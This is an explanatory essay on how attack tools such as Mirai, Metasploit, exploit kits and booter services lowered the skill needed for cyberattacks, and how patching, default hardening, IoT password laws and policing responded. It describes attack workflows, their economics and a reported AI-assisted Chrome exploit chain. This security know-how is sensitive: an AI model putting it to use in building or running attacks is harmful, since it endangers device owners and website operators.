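Software makers responded mostly by hardening their products. They fixed flaws on a regular schedule and, from the early 2000s, sold systems with safer settings on by default. Restricting the tools was hardly an option, because an attack program is as easy to copy as bomb-making instructions and also carries out the attack itself. Hardening worked fairly well on personal computers, but Windows had no firewall on by default until about sixteen years after the first major internet worm. Makers of cameras and home routers then repeated the old mistakes, and governments responded with laws.

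### Three attacks with borrowed tools

On 7 February 2000, Yahoo, then one of the most visited sites on the web, went offline for hours. Over the next few days, similar attacks disrupted eBay, Amazon, CNN and other sites. The attacker was Michael Calce, a 15-year-old from the Montreal area who called himself Mafiaboy. He used other people's software to carry out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which hacked computers, many of them at universities, sent each site more traffic than it could handle. Yahoo could not prevent this by fixing its own software, because the vulnerable computers belonged to other people, who lost little from the attack and had little reason to secure them.

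Jan de Wit's Kournikova worm followed a year later. Windows hid the last part of the attachment's name by default, so the program looked like a picture. In June 2000, Microsoft had released an update that stopped its email program, Outlook, from opening attachments of this kind, but users had to find and install it themselves, and the worm still spread worldwide eight months later. The next version of Outlook blocked such attachments by default.

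Mirai was a program that took over cameras, video recorders and routers. In September 2016 its creator published the source code on a hacking forum. Mirai automated more of the work than earlier tools had. Calce had to gather hacked computers before he could attack, whereas Mirai's code found new devices, broke into them and used them in attacks. Users still needed some technical knowledge to set up the servers that controlled the devices.

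### From emergency teams to monthly patches

The first organised response came after an attack by someone who wrote his own code. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that infected perhaps 6,000 computers, by a rough estimate a tenth of the internet. Programmers at Berkeley and MIT soon worked out how to stop it, but they had trouble spreading the news because many sites had disconnected from the network. Within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, funded the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.

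The centre ran a 24-hour hotline, passed reports of flaws to software makers and published advisories on how to fix them. One expert's analysis could then protect thousands of sites that had no expert of their own, so defending a site took less skill, much as toolkits reduced the skill needed to attack one.

Advisories helped only if people acted on them. The Slammer worm spread in January 2003 through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier. Blaster followed in August, less than four weeks after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. The number of computers infected with Blaster doubled every nine minutes at first, too fast for anyone to respond by hand, so a computer was safe only if its owner had already installed the fix.

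In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing most of its fixes, known as patches, on the second Tuesday of each month, so administrators could set aside time to test and install them. But a finished patch might wait weeks for release, and attackers received each patch on the same day as defenders and could study what the patches changed.

Attackers seem to learn from patches. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, studied attacks on decoy computers in 2002 and 2003. Flaws published with a patch were first attacked after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days for flaws published without one. A monthly patch schedule therefore helps most when owners install patches quickly, and many home users did not install them at all until Windows did so automatically.

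### A firewall that was already on

In a memo on 15 January 2002, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security before new features. The company stopped most new work on Windows for about two months while some 8,500 people took security training and searched the code for flaws. By Microsoft's count, Windows Server 2003 later needed 24 serious security bulletins, compared with 62 for Windows 2000 over a similar period after release. The drop is large, although Microsoft was judging its own work and outside researchers may not have searched the two systems equally hard.

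The engineers also switched features off by default. Windows 2000 servers came with web server software installed, and some owners did not know they were running it when the Code Red worm attacked it in 2001. In Windows Server 2003, an administrator who wanted a web server had to add it.

Home users got a similar change in August 2004 with Service Pack 2, a free update to Windows XP. It turned on the system's firewall, a filter that in its simplest form blocks incoming connections the computer did not ask for. Windows XP had included a firewall since 2001, but it was off unless the user turned it on. Service Pack 2 also pressed users to accept automatic updates.

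Later that year, *USA Today* and a security firm left several computers connected to the internet for two weeks. Within minutes, intruders broke into one that had an older version of Windows XP and no firewall. They did not get into the one with Service Pack 2. A trial with one computer of each kind is weak evidence on its own, but the result is what one would expect from the firewall's design.

A safe default protects people who know nothing about security because a few engineers at the software maker make the decision for them. Suppose that 100 million people use a system and 5% of them ever change its firewall setting. Turning the firewall on by default would raise the number of people it protects from 5 million to 95 million. A tool that needs an open connection would then work on 5% of the computers instead of 95%.

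Turning the firewall on by default also caused problems. It interfered with some games and office programs, and Microsoft let companies delay the update for up to eight months. The firewall also didn't protect users who opened harmful attachments or web pages. Many attackers switched to targeting web browsers, and exploit kits later automated those attacks too.

### Who gains from a published attack tool?

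Some of the tools came from defenders. In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked a network for known flaws and explained how to fix them. Critics said it would help novices break into networks, and newspapers compared its release to handing out guns. Other programmers quickly wrote software to detect its scans, and the predicted wave of break-ins did not follow.

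But many defenders ignored SATAN as well. In late 1996 Farmer used a version of it to check about 2,200 systems without breaking into them. Roughly two-thirds of the systems that belonged to banks, newspapers, government bodies and other prominent organisations had serious weaknesses, about twice the rate among systems he picked at random. The owners could have run the same check for free at any time in the previous year and a half.

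Critics had a stronger case against Metasploit, which H. D. Moore started in 2003. SATAN only reported weaknesses, but Metasploit supplied working exploits in a common format, so a user could run one without understanding it. Its supporters replied that serious attackers already had their own exploits. An administrator facing hundreds of possible flaws needs to know which ones an intruder could use, and a demonstration can persuade a manager who has ignored written warnings.

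Both sides describe something real, and they disagree mainly about who will act sooner. Arora and colleagues set out an attacker's choice in a model that can be simplified as follows:

*profit = g × k × n × (1 − p) − c × k − E*

Here *k* is the number of attacks, *n* the share of computers with the flaw, *p* the share of those that are patched, *g* the gain from each success, *c* the cost of each attack and *E* the cost of getting a working exploit. Suppose an attacker can make 10,000 attempts at one cent each, a tenth of computers have the flaw, and each success is worth $1. If writing the exploit would cost $2,000, attacking loses money even when nobody has the patch. If the exploit is free, attacking pays until 90% of the vulnerable computers are patched. Publishing a tool therefore makes fast patching much more important.

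The studies mostly support the critics on the number of attacks. In a simple before-and-after comparison, Arora and colleagues found that publishing a flaw added about 0.74 attacks a day on each decoy, and that patching a published flaw removed about 0.48. Their more careful models also linked publication to more attacks, but one of them linked patching a published flaw to more attacks too. They had only 14 decoys and nine weeks of records, and attackers used just 44 of the 328 flaws in the sample. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, published in 2015, compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a limited way. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws spread faster and reached more of the possible targets.

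Neither result settles the debate. The researchers counted attacks, not losses, and their counts couldn't include the break-ins a tool prevented. They also studied the disclosure of flaws in general, not just the addition of working exploits to free toolkits. Publicity puts pressure on software makers, and Arora and colleagues cite earlier work that found makers patched sooner when the CERT Coordination Center disclosed a flaw.

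From 2000 that centre used a compromise: it normally gave the maker 45 days, then published the flaw whether or not a patch was ready. The deadline pushes the maker to fix the flaw and gives defenders an adaptation buffer, a period to prepare before the danger becomes widely available. The evidence supports this approach over both instant publication and permanent secrecy, provided that owners can install the patch when it comes out.

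### Mirai and the factory password

Many owners of cameras and routers could not easily install a patch, and manufacturers sold these devices with the same username and password on every unit. Mirai, a botnet (a group of hacked devices under common control), tried logins from a list of 62 such pairs. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked it for seven months using records of its scans of 4.7 million internet addresses, captured copies of the program, and data from its victims.

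Mirai began to spread on 1 August 2016. It infected about 11,000 devices in ten minutes and 64,500 in twenty hours, then settled at 200,000 to 300,000. On 21 September it attacked the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the size of the average attack on that site. The company protecting the site for free had to withdraw, and Krebs moved to a Google service. Researchers concluded that "novice malicious techniques" could threaten even some of the best-defended targets.

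After the code came out on 30 September, the researchers found 33 separate groups of control servers, although some probably had the same owner. On 21 October, an attacker used one of these groups against Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, which made Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter hard to reach. The attacker was probably aiming at gaming services, since the same group of servers was also used against PlayStation and Xbox.

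Judging by traffic at one American internet provider, the Dyn attackers seem to have had the largest botnet, yet Antonakakis and colleagues saw no sign that the group had improved its copy of Mirai. Another group kept adding passwords to its copy, but its botnet ranked only nineteenth in size. Skill in rewriting the program apparently mattered less than getting a working copy and running it. Judging by their targets, some operators also seem to have run booters, which are services that sell attacks.

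The Mirai botnet briefly reached 600,000 devices in late November 2016, when one operator added an attack on a flaw in home routers. The faulty change knocked 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers offline, according to Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*. Deutsche Telekom could update its customers' routers remotely, and the surge in Europe had faded by 10 December. By the end of February 2017, Mirai was down to about 100,000 devices. Infections on Telefónica Colombia's network had fallen by 98.5%, which suggests that some internet providers had stepped in. Automatic updates and a few large providers reduced infections without any action by most device owners.

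### Laws against shared passwords

Device makers had less reason than Microsoft to improve, because the victims of their weak passwords were often strangers such as Krebs. Yet according to *Best Practices for IoT Security* (2020), a unique password for each device is fairly easy to implement and adequate against attacks that rely on default passwords.

The California Legislature passed the first law on the security of connected devices, *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018). Since January 2020, it has required makers to give these devices reasonable security. A device that people can log in to from outside their home network meets the standard if it has a password unique to it or makes the owner create a new login before first use. Only government lawyers, such as the state's Attorney General, can enforce the law. Consumer Reports objected in *CR opposes, unless it is amended, CA 2392* that passwords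 are just one part of reasonable security, so a maker could comply and still sell an unsafe device. Makers can now also comply by meeting the standards of an official security label, which requires an outside test, inspection or certification.

Britain's rules took effect on 29 April 2024. According to the government's guidance to businesses, *Regulations*, they ban universal default and easily guessed passwords, and require makers to tell people how to report flaws and how long a product will receive security updates. That period may be short, as long as the maker states it. *Cyber security of consumer IoT*, a government survey of public information about 70 companies, found that 32 already met the password rules at least in part.

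Enforcement of device security by Britain's regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, has been hard to see. The list of enforcement actions that it began in October 2025 has headings for construction products and product safety but none for device security. The regulator may prefer to settle such cases informally.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers far more products, including software, and came into force in December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours. The duty covers products already on the market. Most of the remaining rules, including a requirement for secure default settings, apply from 11 December 2027, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026).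 The Act does not mention passwords directly, but a shared factory password would probably not meet that requirement.

These laws came slowly. California's took effect just over three years after Mirai's code was released, Britain's after seven and a half, and the main European rules will take effect after eleven. But a law in one place can help people elsewhere, because, as Schneier (2024) argued in *The UK Bans Default Passwords*, manufacturers will not build one device for California and another for everyone else. This is less likely to hold for manufacturers that don't sell in the regulated markets.

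Shared passwords now look uncommon in new products. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026) cites a study that found manuals for 170 home devices, of which 4.7% described a default password. Some makers may leave such passwords out of their manuals. Without a comparable count from 2016, we also can't tell how much of the improvement came from the laws.

Attacks from hacked devices have kept getting larger. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in November 2025 the Aisuru/Kimwolf botnet, whose Aisuru code evolved from Mirai, sent 31.4 terabits per second at one target. That is about fifty times the traffic that hit Krebs. Cloudflare (2026), which protects websites, counted 251 attacks above one terabit per second in the third quarter of 2026, down from 805 in the second. It noted that police had broken up four large device botnets earlier in the year. Even so, traffic it classed as Mirai made up 46.5% of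 the network-level attack traffic it blocked in August, ten years after the original appeared.

Password rules are useful but limited. Antonakakis and colleagues predicted in 2017 that attackers would move from passwords to software flaws, which a unique password does not fix. The rules also apply mainly to new products, while old ones stay in use. A commentator quoted by ICAEW, a British accountancy body, expected it to take many years for every device in homes and businesses to meet the British requirements.

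## Why did exploit kits decline?

Exploit kits probably declined because police broke up the most successful one when faster updates and declining use of two flawed browser plug-ins made it hard to replace. An exploit kit was a rented package that automatically tried a set of exploits on each visitor to a web page. Its customers could infect thousands of computers without knowing anything about the flaws they were exploiting. Browser makers, unlike the makers of cheap cameras, could send fixes to most of their users quickly, so kits are a good test of how well hardening works against a deskilled tool.

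### How the business worked

Specialists divided the work of an attack among themselves, as Grier, Ballard and colleagues describe in *Manufacturing Compromise* (2012):

1. The kit's author collected exploits for browsers and for plug-ins such as Flash and Java, which ran videos and small programs inside web pages. He replaced the exploits as they stopped working.
2. A customer rented the kit and supplied the malicious program he wanted to install.
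3. Traffic sellers sent him visitors, often from ordinary websites that somebody had hacked.
4. The kit checked each visitor's software and tried a matching exploit. If it worked, the kit installed the customer's program without the visitor clicking on anything.

Exploit kits date back to at least 2006. At first, customers bought a licence and ran the kit themselves. A licence for one called Phoenix cost $400 in 2009 and at least $2,200 a few years later. Customers of Blackhole, the most popular kit of 2012, could rent a ready-made server for up to $500 a month, including support. Other services sold the infections themselves, so the customer only had to supply the program to be installed on the infected computers.

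Infections were cheap. One Russian traffic service paid website owners $1.60 per thousand visitors, and screenshots of Blackhole's control panel show that it infected 9–14% of its targets. At that price, a million visitors and a month's rent for the kit would cost $2,100. Each infection would cost about two cents at a 10% success rate, which would produce 100,000 infections, and 21 cents at a 1% rate. Customers probably paid more for traffic, because the sellers took a cut.

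Grier and colleagues studied 77,000 malicious web addresses that Google had found in the spring of 2012. At least 47% of the domains where visitors started led to exploit kits, including 28% that led to Blackhole. The attacks installed 32 families of malware.

Blocking the attack sites one by one was not enough because half of them disappeared within two and a half hours. Google's warning list typically took 17 hours to add even the longer-lived sites that it caught directly. The hacked pages that led visitors to the attack sites typically lasted 44 days, so they were better targets for blocking.

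### How much did Angler earn?

Angler, the leading kit of 2015, has the most quoted figures. In *Threat Spotlight* (2015), Biasini and other researchers at Cisco, which sells network security, estimated that Angler infected 40% of the people it attacked and that one group using it made more than $30 million a year. They worked out the monthly income as follows:

*9,000 people attacked per server × 40% infected × 147 servers × 62% given ransomware × 2.9% who paid × $300 ≈ $2.85 million*

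Ransomware locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment. The group accounted for about half of Angler's activity, so the researchers doubled its yearly income of $34 million to estimate that the whole kit brought in more than $60 million a year.

The figure of 9,000 came from one day on one server, and the researchers assumed that the other 146 servers were equally busy. They took the share of victims who paid from someone else's research. If only 1% paid, the estimate of the group's income would fall to about $12 million a year. Cisco published its estimate while announcing that it had disrupted Angler, when a large figure was good publicity.

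The 40% infection rate covers only visitors on whom the server tried exploits. The server showed some kind of Angler page to more than 90,000 internet addresses but tried exploits on only about 9,000, so it infected about 4% of everyone who arrived. Angler didn't attack plug-ins that a visitor had not installed, according to Sophos, another security firm. Blackhole's 9–14% may count visitors differently, so it would be wrong to conclude that Angler was three or four times as effective.

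### Two arrests with different results

In January 2013, Blackhole's author, known as Paunch, was doing well enough to buy custom exploits for a second, more expensive kit, according to Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013). Police arrested him that October, and Blackhole soon faded, but rival kits took over its market. Angler appeared late that year, and by May 2015 it made up over 80% of the kit attacks that Sophos detected, according to Naked Security's *Is the Angler exploit kit dead?* (2016).

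According to Kaspersky Lab, a Russian gang called Lurk built the Angler exploit kit to infect computers with its own bank-theft program and began renting out the kit in 2013. On 1 June 2016, Russia's security service announced that it had helped detain about 50 members of a gang that had stolen 1.7 billion roubles, about $25 million (Reuters' *Russia's FSB security service says arrests hackers who defrauded banks* (2016)). Sophos recorded its last Angler attack on the morning of 7 June.

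This time no rival filled the gap. According to Proofpoint's *Where are the exploits of yesteryear?* (2017), kit activity in early 2017 was still only about a tenth of its level a year earlier. The trade had survived arrests in 2013, so something else had probably changed by 2016, although two cases are too few to prove it.

### How much of the fall came before June?

Much of the decline came before Angler disappeared. Proofpoint, which sells email security, found that by May 2016 kit activity had dropped 94% from its January high. If that figure covers all of May, much of the drop must have come in April or early May.

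Other records also show the trade changing before June. By 11 May a rival kit, Neutrino, was delivering a ransomware program that researchers had previously seen only from Angler, according to Proofpoint's *Is Angler EK Sleeping with the Fishes?* (2016). Angler's traffic was falling steeply by mid-May. Another large kit, Nuclear, had gone quiet around the end of April. The security firm Symantec saw nothing from it after the first week of May, though Proofpoint's data seem to show it active later that month, as Paganini notes in *Exploit kit traffic drops by 96% since April, what is happening?* (2016).

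Exploit kit activity in the third quarter was 65% lower than in the second and 93% lower than in the first, according to Proofpoint figures that Loeb (2016) summarised. Activity in the second quarter was therefore already about 80% lower than in the first. Most of the drop had happened by the second quarter, when Angler was still running for all but the last three weeks.

The arrests can explain some of this, because they took place in May, before the announcement (Dissent, 2017, *Russia Arrests Nine More Involved with the Lurk Malware*). They don't easily explain why Nuclear stopped when it did, but they are the most likely reason that Angler disappeared, particularly since Russian officials later accused nine more suspects of belonging to the group that developed it. However, Naked Security was right to caution that the timing alone doesn't prove the connection.

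Prices suggest that customers still wanted kits. As Angler disappeared, Neutrino doubled its rent from $3,500 to $7,000 a month, according to one report that Loeb cites, while Naked Security put the rise at about 20%. A price rise fits the sudden loss of a major supplier better than a loss of interest among customers. Neutrino shut down in September, after Cisco and the web-hosting company GoDaddy closed down many of the malicious advertising campaigns that sent traffic to it.

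All these figures come from security firms, which count attacks on their own customers and benefit when people worry about attacks. Some are careless, such as the impossible fall of "300 percent" during 2016 that Trustwave's threat intelligence manager described. Comparing later months with a January peak also makes the decline look as steep as possible.

But two of the firms' figures agree fairly well. Dark Reading's *Exploit Kit-Based Attacks Decline Dramatically* (2017) reports that Trend Micro counted 27 million kit attacks in 2015 and 8.8 million in 2016, a fall of 67%. Proofpoint's percentages give a yearly fall of about 66% if we assume that activity in each quarter of 2015 matched the first quarter of 2016, and that the last quarter of 2016 matched the third. The collapse was therefore probably real, even if no single figure is exact.

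### What had changed since 2013

In 2013 kits relied heavily on Java. Then Java's maker, Oracle, began blocking many of the small Java programs on web pages by default. Duncan shows in *After Flash, what will exploit kits focus on next?* (2015) that six major kits stopped using Java exploits between mid-August and late September 2014. The trade continued because the kits switched to Flash. Biasini found that by July 2015 almost three-quarters of the exploits that the Angler kit served were for Flash.

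Flash then became harder to attack too. Chrome and Firefox isolated it from the rest of the computer or refused to run outdated versions. Qualys, a firm that scans computers for flaws, found that its customers fixed those in Flash about 40% faster in 2016 than in 2015, according to an article on Proofpoint's website. A security strategist at Adobe, which made Flash, credited many changes, including a Windows 10 feature that made a common type of memory error harder to exploit. Oracle also announced that it would drop the Java browser plug-in.

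Kit authors were running out of new exploits. According to Proofpoint, the newest flaw that any major kit used was one Adobe had fixed on 12 May 2016. A year later, almost any fully updated computer was safe from the kits on sale. In earlier years, many computers had gone weeks or months without updates, so kits could succeed with exploits for flaws that already had a fix.

Proofpoint also noted that many kits worked better where software piracy was common, because unlicensed copies of Windows did not get regular updates. This is evidence that hardening contributed to the decline, since the arrests took the same kit away from customers everywhere and so would not explain a regional difference. Proofpoint gave no figures for it.

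The shortage of new exploits is harder to interpret. Flaws may have become more difficult to find. But kit authors also bought or developed new exploits, and police had just arrested some of the most capable authors, so the arrests may explain part of the shortage. Another part may be a return to normal after 2015, which was an unusually good year for attackers. A leak that year from Hacking Team, a company that sold surveillance software, gave them working Flash exploits for free.

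Necurs, a botnet that sent huge amounts of malicious email, also went silent around 1 June 2016, but by December criminals were using it again to send ransomware. Exploit kits and malicious email had both suffered serious disruption, but only email recovered fully. Email attackers could still rely on people opening attachments, while the kits needed software flaws that were getting scarce. The arrests probably explain why the kits collapsed so abruptly, but hardening better explains why they didn't recover.

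### One fix against thousands of users

People who use the same exploit kit share its weaknesses, so one update can disrupt all of them. Suppose that 1,000 customers rent a kit with one exploit and each infects 1,000 computers a month, for a total of a million. If an update repairs 90% of the vulnerable computers, the total falls to 100,000, and nobody has to identify a single customer. If 1,000 experts each infected 1,000 computers through a different flaw instead, the same update would stop only 900 of their million infections.

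Competing kits also often relied on the same exploits. Duncan found that in July 2015 Angler, Neutrino, Nuclear, Magnitude and Rig were all using the same exploit from the Hacking Team leak. One Flash update therefore blocked the newest exploit in all five kits.

Grier and colleagues could tell which kit was behind an attack from the pattern of its web addresses, because all of a kit's customers ran the same author's code. A filter that recognised the pattern could block all of those customers' attacks.

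But a kit's author can fix a weakness shared by all its customers as easily as a software maker can exploit it. Angler's developers changed the pattern of its addresses four times between 3 July and 5 August 2015, and customers did not have to understand the change. New exploits also reached all customers at once. Angler's activity peaked that July when its developers added two exploits from the leak, although the number of servers stayed about the same.

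Most kits also carried several exploits, so one update rarely made a kit useless. A computer with an up-to-date copy of Flash might still have an old version of Internet Explorer, Microsoft's browser. Defenders had to keep fixing flaws faster than a few skilled authors could supply exploits for new ones.

Arrests and software updates probably worked better together than either would have alone. An exploit kit's author can replace exploits as updates block them, but once he is in custody nobody does, and the kit becomes less effective as more people update. His customers rented the kit because they lacked the skill to build one, so they can't repair it themselves.

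### Where the attackers went

Displacement limited what defenders gained, because attackers moved to another tool or target when one was closed to them. Criminals had spread Locky ransomware, the Dridex bank-theft program and an information stealer called Gootkit mainly through exploit kits. By early 2017 they were mainly using email instead, according to the article on Proofpoint's website. Many of the emails carried Office documents with macros, small built-in programs that ran if the reader allowed them. Some hacked websites showed Chrome users a fake prompt to install a missing font, but the download was an advertising fraud program.

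Cisco also reported in 2017 that exploit kit activity had fallen and malicious email had risen, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cisco Cybersecurity Report*. But not all of that email replaced kits. In July 2015, when Angler was near its height, a reader of Duncan's post wrote that companies had already been flooded for weeks with documents containing malicious macros, so some criminals would probably have moved to email anyway.

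Analysts disagreed about whether the new methods took less effort. Patrick Wheeler of Proofpoint said it was much easier to trick people into installing a program than to exploit a flaw. Karl Sigler of Trustwave replied that a good trick required research or a network for sending spam, so it was not necessarily cheaper or easier. Both could be right, because attackers can rent spam networks, as they can exploit kits.

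By 2016 criminals could also rent ransomware, sometimes with the servers to control it. These services did not depend on any one way of getting into a computer. A customer who lost access to Angler could send the same ransomware by email, as Locky's distributors did, and browser updates would not stop it.

None of these firms counted infections of every kind, so it is unknown how much harm moved to other methods. For example, if kits caused 100 of 200 infections, and kit infections then fell by 90% while email infections rose by 60, the total would fall by only 15%, to 170. The actual change could have been better or worse.

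Even if attackers had replaced every exploit kit with attacks that rely on tricking people, some people would have been better off. A kit could infect someone who only visited a reputable news site, whereas a fake document or font works only if the victim makes a mistake, so caution and training can help. Many people still fall for such tricks. In one called ClickFix, a fake error message or security check persuades people to run the attacker's command themselves. According to The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026), ClickFix was behind 47% of the 2025 cases in which Microsoft's Defender Experts team identified how attackers first got in. Those cases come from organisations that pay for Microsoft's help, and may not be typical of home users.

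### Have exploit kits come back?

Kits never disappeared completely. Rig outlasted Angler, somebody published the source code of another kit, Sundown, and criminals assembled new kits from pieces of old ones. Some groups kept their kits private. By 2026, powerful kits were again reaching ordinary criminals, this time for attacks on iPhones.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces one such package, which contained 23 iPhone exploits. In February 2025 a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it. That summer, suspected Russian spies used it on hacked Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year criminals in China were using it on fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency. Google's researchers did not know how it passed from one group to another but suspected a market in second-hand exploits. None of the exploits worked on the latest version of iOS.

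Another package, DarkSword, spread even faster. Surveillance companies and suspected state hackers had been using it since at least November 2025, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026). Researchers disclosed it in March 2026, and within a week someone had posted a newer version on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In *An Instagram ad was all it took* (2026), Pogorelec describes how one iPhone was infected when an ad loaded while its owner was scrolling.

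The trade in website visitors has also returned. An operation called DeadTag took over web addresses that online shops had stopped using but still loaded code from, then sold some of the shops' visitors. One buyer used both DarkSword and Coruna. Sites connected to the network received an estimated 135 million visits a month, but most visitors would not have had the right phone and software version. The researchers did not report how many phones were infected, so this trade may or may not be close to the size of Angler's.

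Spies are also using kits on personal computers. Arghire (2026) reports in *BlueMoon Exploit Kit Chains Recent Chrome, Windows Zero-Days* that several espionage groups adopted BlueMoon, a kit that used flaws in Chrome and Windows before fixes were available. If BlueMoon spreads as Coruna did, criminals may get it later, but by then updates should protect many of their targets.

The shortage of new exploits that helped limit exploit kits after 2016 may also be ending. In October 2026 the security company XBOW used a publicly available OpenAI model to build a working attack on Chrome from three flaws in six days, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). Google has fixed all three flaws. XBOW's staff are specialists, so this doesn't show that a novice could do the same. But a kit needs only one skilled author, and if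 AI lets that author replace exploits in days, updates will have to reach users faster to have the same effect.

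## Can policing reduce the number of unskilled attackers?

Policing can reduce attacks by unskilled people, but most measured reductions lasted only weeks or months. The best evidence concerns booters, websites that customers pay to flood a chosen target with traffic. Police have closed booters, arrested their operators, visited their customers and bought search adverts to warn newcomers. Laws against attack tools have helped to convict some sellers but hardly affect the free programs that many novices use.

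### From craft to rented service

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how a few skilled people in the 1980s broke into computers with tools they had built themselves. In the 1990s beginners gathered around these experts online and used their tools, rather like apprentices. Experts then began selling tools, but many buyers could not get them to work and paid others for help. Sellers eventually found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and charge for the result, a model known as cybercrime-as-a-service.

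Zeus, a program for stealing bank details, cost several thousand dollars a copy until its source code leaked and the market for copies collapsed. Sellers then charged customers a monthly fee to set up and maintain Zeus, according to Collier, Clayton and colleagues (2020) in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*.

In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues argue that criminals like these face much the same problems as the founders of technology start-ups. Their model has six stages, which apply to booters roughly as follows:

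1. **Preconditions.** The internet was full of badly configured computers that attackers could trick into sending traffic to a victim, and some gamers wanted to knock their opponents offline.
2. **Barriers to entry.** An operator needs equipment and some skill, although leaked copies of booter code have made starting easier.
3. **Routes to scale.** Operators sell monthly subscriptions, and large booters sell attack capacity to smaller ones.
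4. **Bottlenecks.** Somebody has to keep the servers running, collect payments and answer customers.
5. **Weak defenders.** Many victims are home users without special protection, and the operator may live in another country.
6. **Saturation.** Growth slows as booters compete for the same customers and resources.

Criminals also can't raise money from investors, so their profits must pay for any new product. On the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers compare this to running a start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". The model doesn't predict how large a particular crime will grow, but it gives police more ways to intervene than arresting a programmer.

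### Why code is not the hard part

For their study of tedious work in cybercrime, Collier and colleagues held eleven interviews with people who ran or maintained booters. One former operator said creating the website was easy but "providing the power to run it is the tricky part". Hosting companies kept closing the servers, so operators had to find new ones, move everything over and calm customers whose attacks had stopped working. Few competent people wanted this job, and when one left, the booter could quickly lose its reputation.

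The work was also dull. The same operator lost all motivation after almost a year, and other hackers gave him little credit for what amounted to office administration. Police can take advantage of this by making the job more tiresome, even if they can't arrest everyone who does it.

Many small booters resell attacks from larger ones. One operator said that 70% of his capacity came from other sites. Closing a large supplier can therefore disable several websites at once. Catching an exploit kit's author had a similar effect on the people who rented his kit.

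Payment is another weak point. A booter called vDOS made more than $600,000 in two years, according to Brian Krebs. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) cites research that found that when PayPal shut down accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Although vDOS probably remained profitable until police arrested its operators, many customers evidently didn't want an attack enough to learn a new way of paying.

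### Measuring arrests and closures

*Booting the Booters* was one of the first studies to test whether police action reduced this kind of crime. The researchers used five years of records from decoy servers that imitated the badly configured computers that booters use, along with the running attack totals that most booters displayed on their websites. Operators could have inflated these totals, but statistical tests found little sign of it among the largest booters.

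The researchers modelled weekly attacks on the decoys from June 2016 to April 2019. In simplified form, the model is:

*expected attacks = e^(trend + season + event)*

Attacks trended upwards by about 1% a week. The event term is zero in ordinary weeks and negative when attacks fall below the expected level. It was −0.393 for the FBI's action in December 2018, which means attacks were about 32% lower than expected (e^−0.393 ≈ 0.68). Five drops were statistically significant.

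| Event | Date | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section | October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| British court sentences a man over vDOS | December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police close Webstresser, the largest booter | April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| US court sentences a creator of Mirai, amid other police actions | October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
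| FBI seizes 15 booter domains and announces three arrests | December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

Closures worked best when they affected many booters at once. Many customers found and compared booters on HackForums, and its owner closed its booter section after a phone call from an FBI agent. The 2018 seizures shut two of the three largest booters but left the third with about 60% of the market.

Court cases had no consistent effect. Several other sentences during the period produced no significant drop, including a two-year term for a teenager whose booter, Titanium Stresser, had reportedly launched 1.7 million attacks. The effect of arrests is harder to judge. In December 2016, police in 13 countries arrested 34 people, mostly suspected customers, and questioned 101, but this fell within the 13 weeks after HackForums closed its booter section, so the model can't separate the effects of the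 two events.

Another weakness of the method is that Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks were unusually low and then matched them to events in the news. With so many arrests and sentencings to choose from, some matches could be coincidences. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely for the main results. After police closed Webstresser, for example, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but rose by 146% in the Netherlands, probably because booter users were taking revenge on the Dutch police who had led the operation.

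*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) separately studied the December 2018 seizures, using traffic from two internet providers and a major exchange where networks connect. It also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter soon reopened at a new address.

### Warnings for people who search for a booter

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts aimed at young people in the UK who searched for booters. The adverts warned that booter attacks were illegal, and the campaign cost a few thousand pounds.

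To compare attacks on British and American targets, the researchers scaled both counts to 100 in June 2016 and measured how steeply they rose. In 2017 the slope was 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. During the campaign the American slope rose to 6.8, while the British slope fell to −0.1. The British slope would have been about 4.1 if it had risen in the same proportion as the American one. Attacks on Britain stayed level until August, then jumped and began growing again.

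This is good evidence for such a cheap measure, but it does not come from a controlled trial. The researchers knew where the victims were but not where the attackers were, and assumed that the two were often in the same country. The British vDOS sentence also came just before the adverts started and may explain part of the early effect. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results when police later tried similar adverts in other European countries.

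### Larger waves, smaller returns

Police forces coordinate much of their work against booters under the name Operation PowerOFF. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then running. A second wave on 5 May 2023 took 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had already lost domains in the first wave.

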